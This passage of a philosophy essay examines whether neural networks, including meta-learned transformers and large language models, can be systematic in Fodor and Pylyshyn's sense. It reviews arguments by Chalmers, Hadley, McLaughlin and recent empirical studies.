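A system that gains a few direct links but can still expand its abbreviations when necessary doesn't escape the dilemma, because it would still depend on classical symbols for the difficult cases. Lormand says that a system avoids a language of thought only if it cannot expand its abbreviations at all when making inferences, and that Chalmers seems to miss this.

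The experiment seems to meet this condition for its one inference. The network turned the active pattern into the passive one without unpacking it, and Chalmers used the decoder only to read the answer. The network also didn't need a stored link for every case, since it had none for the 50 test sentences. Lormand assumes that an abbreviation is a blob that may look nothing like the one for a similar sentence. This is true of an arbitrary code but apparently not of a RAAM, where similar sentences can have similar patterns and a network can learn to treat them alike.

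But Lormand's rule about X and Y applies to things that the clerks have never connected with it. The transformation network applied one operation to new combinations of ten familiar words, after training on most of the combinations. This is more than association between whole sentences but much less than a general rule. To answer Lormand convincingly, a network would need to apply its rule to words that did not appear in that role during training, without unpacking them.

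### Words and roles in present-day language models

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, investigated a similar question, whether ordinary networks develop something like tensor products without being designed to. They fitted an equation to a network's internal patterns. The equation builds a tensor product from the words and their roles, then stretches and rotates the result. When they replaced the network's own pattern with the equation's output, the network's behaviour changed little if at all, both in small networks that manipulate lists and in seven large language models.

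They also edited the patterns. In the pattern for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model behaved as if it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This bears on Fodor and McLaughlin's claim because the role of "clever" was not written out as a separate symbol, yet changing it in the pattern changed what the model did.

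The equation also passes a test like Hadley's. McCoy and colleagues fitted it on sentences where "scientist" was never the subject, and it still gave the right pattern for sentences where "scientist" was. This tests only the equation, because the model had no doubt seen scientists as subjects many times. But the result would be hard to explain if the model stored "scientist as subject" as a separate item, so it suggests that the model combines words with roles in a regular way, which Chalmers's experiment could not establish.

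The stretching and rotating matter for Balogh's method because they can leave the structure intact while spreading it over every unit, so that no single number can be interpreted on its own. Removing units one at a time would then make the pattern look thoroughly distributed, even though a simple calculation could recover each word and its role.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, give a reason to be cautious about concluding that a model uses a role because the role can be found in it. They tested three language models of 12 to 27 billion parameters on groups of four sentences in which the same person is either agent or patient and comes either first or second. Simple classifiers could identify the person's role almost perfectly from the models' full internal state, even for pairs of people absent from the classifiers' training. They did much worse with one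 small part of that state, which other researchers had found to be readable as a list of concepts, and worse than with a random part of the same size. So a model can keep the concepts in one place, much like the plain sum that doesn't record who loves whom, and the information about roles elsewhere.

Dawlah and colleagues then pushed the models' internal state in the direction associated with being the agent. In two of the three models this changed whom the model named as the agent, but by their measure it did not change the underlying assignment of roles any more than control pushes did. They measured the change in the difference between the sentence where the person is the agent and the one where the person is the patient, so a push that moved both equally would count as no change. The negative result therefore doesn't contradict the successful edits by McCoy and colleagues, who changed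 the role of a particular word in a particular sentence.

With those edits included, the evidence is now fairly strong that a network can act on structure that is only implicit in its patterns. The evidence that the operations are holistic in Chalmers's sense is weaker, because a language model passes its patterns through dozens of layers and could extract individual words in some of them before it produces an answer.

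## Can networks be systematic, or must they be?

Fodor and McLaughlin had a further reply that applies even if a network can use implicit structure. A reviewer for the journal *Cognition* had asked whether Smolensky could simply add mechanisms that respond to the structure in a tensor product without writing out the parts. Chalmers's passive network does something similar. Fodor and McLaughlin answered that the question missed the point. In a passage Chalmers quotes, they say connectionists must explain "how it could be a law that cognitive capacities are systematic".

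On their view, systematicity is a law of nature, and a classical system obeys it because of the way it builds complex symbols. Smolensky could no doubt wire a network that represents aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but he could just as well wire one that represents aRb if and only if it represents some unrelated thought, zSq. An architecture that permits both doesn't explain why we only ever find minds in which aRb is paired with bRa.

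No experiment on a single network can answer this objection, because Fodor and McLaughlin were willing to grant that a systematic network is possible.

### Rewiring and development

Chalmers accepts for the sake of argument that there is such a law. He takes it to mean that every mind that develops under normal human conditions turns out to be compositional. The law doesn't cover what would happen if someone changed the wiring. A human brain with slightly different wiring might not support compositional thought either, and nobody takes this to show that human systematicity is an accident. Whether systematicity is an accident depends on whether the system would still have become compositional if it had developed in a different environment.

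He concludes that a complete connectionist psychology needs two things:

- (a) a property P such that any network with P is compositional and systematic;
- (b) an account of development on which a network with P results from any reasonable starting state and environment.

Chalmers says connectionists had supplied (a) but not (b), because psychologists still understood development very poorly. P might be innate, or development might tend to reach it from many different starting points. In a note, he adds that a full explanation might also have to cover how evolution produced the starting state.

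A classicist could reply that a rewired brain would no longer run a classical system, so classicism still explains why normal brains are systematic. That seems right, but a rewired network would no longer have P either. The fair comparison is between classical systems and networks with P. Connectionist networks in general are a much wider class, so it isn't surprising that being one doesn't guarantee systematicity.

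The claim that (a) was already established seems too generous. P has to be something other than systematicity itself, or (a) is trivial. For tensor products, a good candidate for P is that the same multiplication combines any concept with any role. It's harder to say what P is for a RAAM. Some trained RAAMs handle new sentences well and others don't, and Chalmers doesn't identify the property of the weights that explains the difference.

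### What classical systems take for granted

In 1993 McLaughlin denied that the passive network was a counterexample. Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, attributes two complaints to him. The network ignored details of the passive, such as the change in the verb's ending, and it relied on training to associate active sentences with passive ones. Hadley thinks the first complaint sets a stricter standard than Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 examples, which are about taking representations apart and reordering them. He answers the second by saying that weights produced by training in a laboratory might be innate in an evolved creature.

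Part of this disagreement is about the word "systematic". As Hadley summarizes McLaughlin's definition, an agent is systematic only if its architecture causally ensures that it can think aRb if and only if it can think bRa. Getting fifty out of fifty passives right doesn't show that a network meets this definition. Hadley accepts the definition but applies it only to thinking and understanding, whereas McLaughlin also included believing and preferring. It is far from clear that everyone who can believe that Kim sees a tree can also believe that a tree sees Kim.

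Hadley's main argument is that classical parts don't guarantee systematicity either. A system with symbols for a, R and b still needs a procedure that can form bRa as well as aRb, and classicists assume it has one. If that assumption is allowed, connectionists may likewise assume suitable weights. Natural selection could have produced either, and once either is in place, systematic behaviour follows with the same necessity. Smolensky had gone further and said that classicists get systematicity by stipulation. Hadley thinks this is unfair, because language-processing programs contain algorithms of roughly the right kind, even if classicists left the details open.

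Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, describe how to build a classical system that isn't systematic. Suppose a system has three names and the relation "introduced". If any name can go in any of the three places, there are 27 possible thoughts. If only Ann can come first and only Bill or Claire can fill the other two places, there are four. The system can then think "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that the second rule is more complicated and needs some special reason, so they call classical systems systematic "by default".

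This is an advantage, but it does not establish a law, because one would still have to explain why minds use the simpler rule. Hadley similarly points out that formal logic has very simple rules for building formulas, but this is hardly evidence that the laws of nature require brains to use them. So neither side has shown that systematicity is necessary, though the classical explanation needs fewer special assumptions.

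Hadley also doubts that the law holds at every age, because he cites evidence that children don't show strong forms of systematicity when they first learn language. That evidence fits Chalmers's version of the law, which covers only developed minds, but it makes (b) more pressing.

### Evolution and learning together

In *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation*, a commentary on the philosopher Andy Clark, Chalmers suggests that an account of development might start from the idea that evolution tends to build in what is useful in almost every environment and leaves the rest to learning. Systematicity is a good candidate for being built in. There are trees to the left of lakes and lakes to the left of trees, and the same is true of very many other objects and relations. A creature that could represent only one of each pair would often meet situations it couldn't represent. Systematicity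 might still be partly learned if the learning were quick and reliable, which could explain why some animals seem to be only partly systematic.

The commentary also extends the idea of systematicity. In a classical system only complex symbols have internal structure, so the symbol for "cat" is no more like the symbol for "dog" than it is like the one for "elephant". In a trained network, even the representations of simple concepts have internal structure, and similar things have similar patterns. Chalmers calls this deep systematicity. If such a network has been trained on cats, mice and elephants and is then given a hamster, it will probably represent the hamster with a pattern close to the one for "mouse" and process it in a similar way.

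This sketch of (b) gives a reason why selection would favour systematic minds, but not the mechanism that selection would produce. Chalmers also doubted that back-propagation alone could make a network systematic, since it ties the network too closely to associations between inputs and outputs. Clark had suggested choosing the order of the training examples carefully. Chalmers guessed loosely that this might bring a 20 or 30 per cent improvement, when something more like 200 per cent was needed. Today's language models still learn by back-propagation, so he probably underestimated it, although they also have different architectures and far more data.

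### Practising on a hundred thousand small languages

The current round of the dispute began when Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, said they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but a very small one with about 1.4 million weights. They trained it by meta-learning, in which a network is trained on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning.

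Each problem uses a miniature language in which phrases of made-up words stand for sequences of coloured circles. In one of them, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. "Fep" repeats the previous colour three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. The network receives up to 14 worked examples and a new phrase, which it has to translate into circles. The next problem has a different language, in which "dax" may mean green or be the word for repeating. Because the meanings keep changing, the network can't store them in its weights and has to work them out from the examples each time. It trained on 100,000 such languages, and then its weights were fixed.

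Lake and Baroni tested the network and 25 people on a language that was new to both. The test included a word that the examples showed only in isolation, so using it in a longer phrase required something like Hadley's strong systematicity. People gave the correct answer 80.7 per cent of the time and the network 82.4 per cent. The scores are similar partly because Lake and Baroni also trained the network on human-like mistakes, in about the proportions that people make them. The best of ten training runs got everything right when the network gave its single best answer to each phrase.

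The method also helped on an established test in which a network learns what "jump" means from one example and must then follow commands such as "jump around right twice". The error rate was 99.27 per cent with ordinary training and 0.22 per cent with the method. But when the test required longer outputs than those in training, the network failed every time.

If this kind of training reliably produced systematic networks, it would go some way towards supplying (b). Arguing from the classical side in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) say that such a training method would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism. A single systematic network would not, because Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that networks could implement systematic abilities. Woydt and colleagues deny that Lake and Baroni have found such a method.

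### Where the trained network breaks down

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version trained only on correct answers, without the human mistakes. They kept the language and worked examples from Lake and Baroni's test but used 100 other phrases, each with every possible assignment of words and colours. The network got 51 phrases right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

One failure involved phrases of the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", where the examples showed "blue" only on its own. "Surround" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, and "after" reverses the two halves, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network was right in 46 per cent of cases, or 70 per cent if another way of grouping the words is also accepted. Yet it could handle "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which has the same structure. Its accuracy also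 varied with the colour used in place of blue, from 62 per cent for green down to 16 per cent for yellow. Brenden Lake suggested in correspondence that the order of the examples might be the cause. Shuffling them raised the overall figures to 64 and 86 per cent, but neither the order nor the colour should affect a systematic learner.

The network also had trouble with rules unlike those in its training, where every rule produced between two and eight circles. It could learn to produce a colour two to eight times, though less accurately as the number rose, but not once or nine times. The failure at nine may not mean much, because Woydt and colleagues note that the set-up limits answers to eight circles. But length can't explain the failure at one. It also can't explain a further result. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained the network without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably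 handle such rules.

Lake and Baroni had already conceded that meta-learning alone will not let a standard network handle problems outside the range of its training, so the failures at one and nine mostly confirm that limit. The 25 phrases at zero are more damaging because they come from the same language as the original test. Lake and Baroni don't seem to have published a reply to Goodale and Mascarenhas. Nobody has given people the new phrases, so there is no human comparison. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, which seems likely for repeating a colour once but less certain for the ambiguous phrases.

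Woydt and colleagues found another reason for caution. Of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni set aside to check the network during training, 179 had a combination of rules that also occurred in the training set, if we ignore which words and colours stand for what. They also report that the network got only 41 per cent right on one language, where it confused "twice" with "thrice". This result is harder to interpret because the network they tested appears to be the version that learned to imitate human mistakes, so some of its errors may be ones it was trained to make.

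### Good behaviour without an explanation

Even if the network had passed all these tests, Goodale and Mascarenhas argue, it wouldn't have met the challenge. Their example is a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store them as a list and behave perfectly systematically. But if every mind that speaks the language has exactly these four, the list doesn't explain why none of them has only three, while an analysis of the sentences into a, b and R does.

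The example is a fair objection to anyone who treats a test score as an explanation, but it is less effective against Chalmers, who never treated behaviour alone as enough. If we found a property P that makes a network systematic, and could explain why training produces P, we would have an explanation of why no mind has only three of the sentences. Finding P requires looking inside the network.

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) survey the evidence with this distinction in mind in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. They think test scores can understate or overstate how systematic a network is. One popular test asks networks to translate sentences into logical formulas. When other researchers removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and made similar changes that preserved their meaning, the same kinds of network did much better. By contrast, a transformer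 trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan became very good at predicting the next turn, but it had apparently learned streets that don't exist, and after a detour it produced far fewer valid routes.

The survey finds mixed evidence about what is inside transformers. Some language models seem to have a mechanism for binding things to their properties, and researchers have extracted components that do the same job when moved to a new context. But in one experiment, researchers could read a task's hidden variables off a network's activity, and the network failed to use them on new combinations. P therefore has to be something the network uses, not just something an observer can find in it. The edits by McCoy and colleagues, which moved "clever" from one noun to another, are stronger evidence of such use because they changed what the models did.

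### Language models and children

Large language models never trained on Lake and Baroni's exercises, but their ordinary training may provide something similar. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, review findings that suggest learning to predict text is a kind of meta-learning. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, explain how this could work. A text often introduces a new term and then uses it in new combinations a few lines later. Training a model to predict those lines rewards it for learning how to combine unfamiliar words and gives it a great deal of practice.

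In Lake and Baroni's own tests, the language model GPT-4 scored only 58 per cent on their task. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite this against the idea that broad training is enough, but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and much stronger models have since replaced it. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that networks now show compositionality comparable to that of humans when both face the same standards. They note that a language model in conversation doesn't seem like a system that understands "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs". Later they say more cautiously that a gap remains, though it is smaller than ever. For example, a change of capitalization or a misspelling can lead a model to answer an unsafe request that it would otherwise refuse.

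Something like (b) may already hold for language models. Different companies have trained many of them separately, from different random starting weights, and apparently none understands one of the two sentences about dogs and cats but not the other. It's difficult to be more precise, because testing for Hadley's strong systematicity requires knowing which positions a word occupied in training, and Vegner and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check this for large models.

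A classicist might object that the networks get their systematicity from the training text. Griffiths and colleagues themselves stress that these networks learn from data produced by symbolic systems, such as human language and computer code. This isn't a problem for (b) as such, since Chalmers allowed the environment to play a part, and children also learn from people who already speak systematically. But Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals are systematic too, and animals have no such text to learn from. Explaining their systematicity would require something more like Chalmers's lakes and trees.

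The amount of data language models train on is a bigger obstacle to treating them as an account of human development. They learn from trillions of words. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people learn from roughly 10 to 100 million, and models trained on that little text are far less impressive. Lake and Baroni call their own procedure "not developmentally plausible". Irie and Lake know of no successful meta-learning model trained on the kind and quantity of experience a child has.
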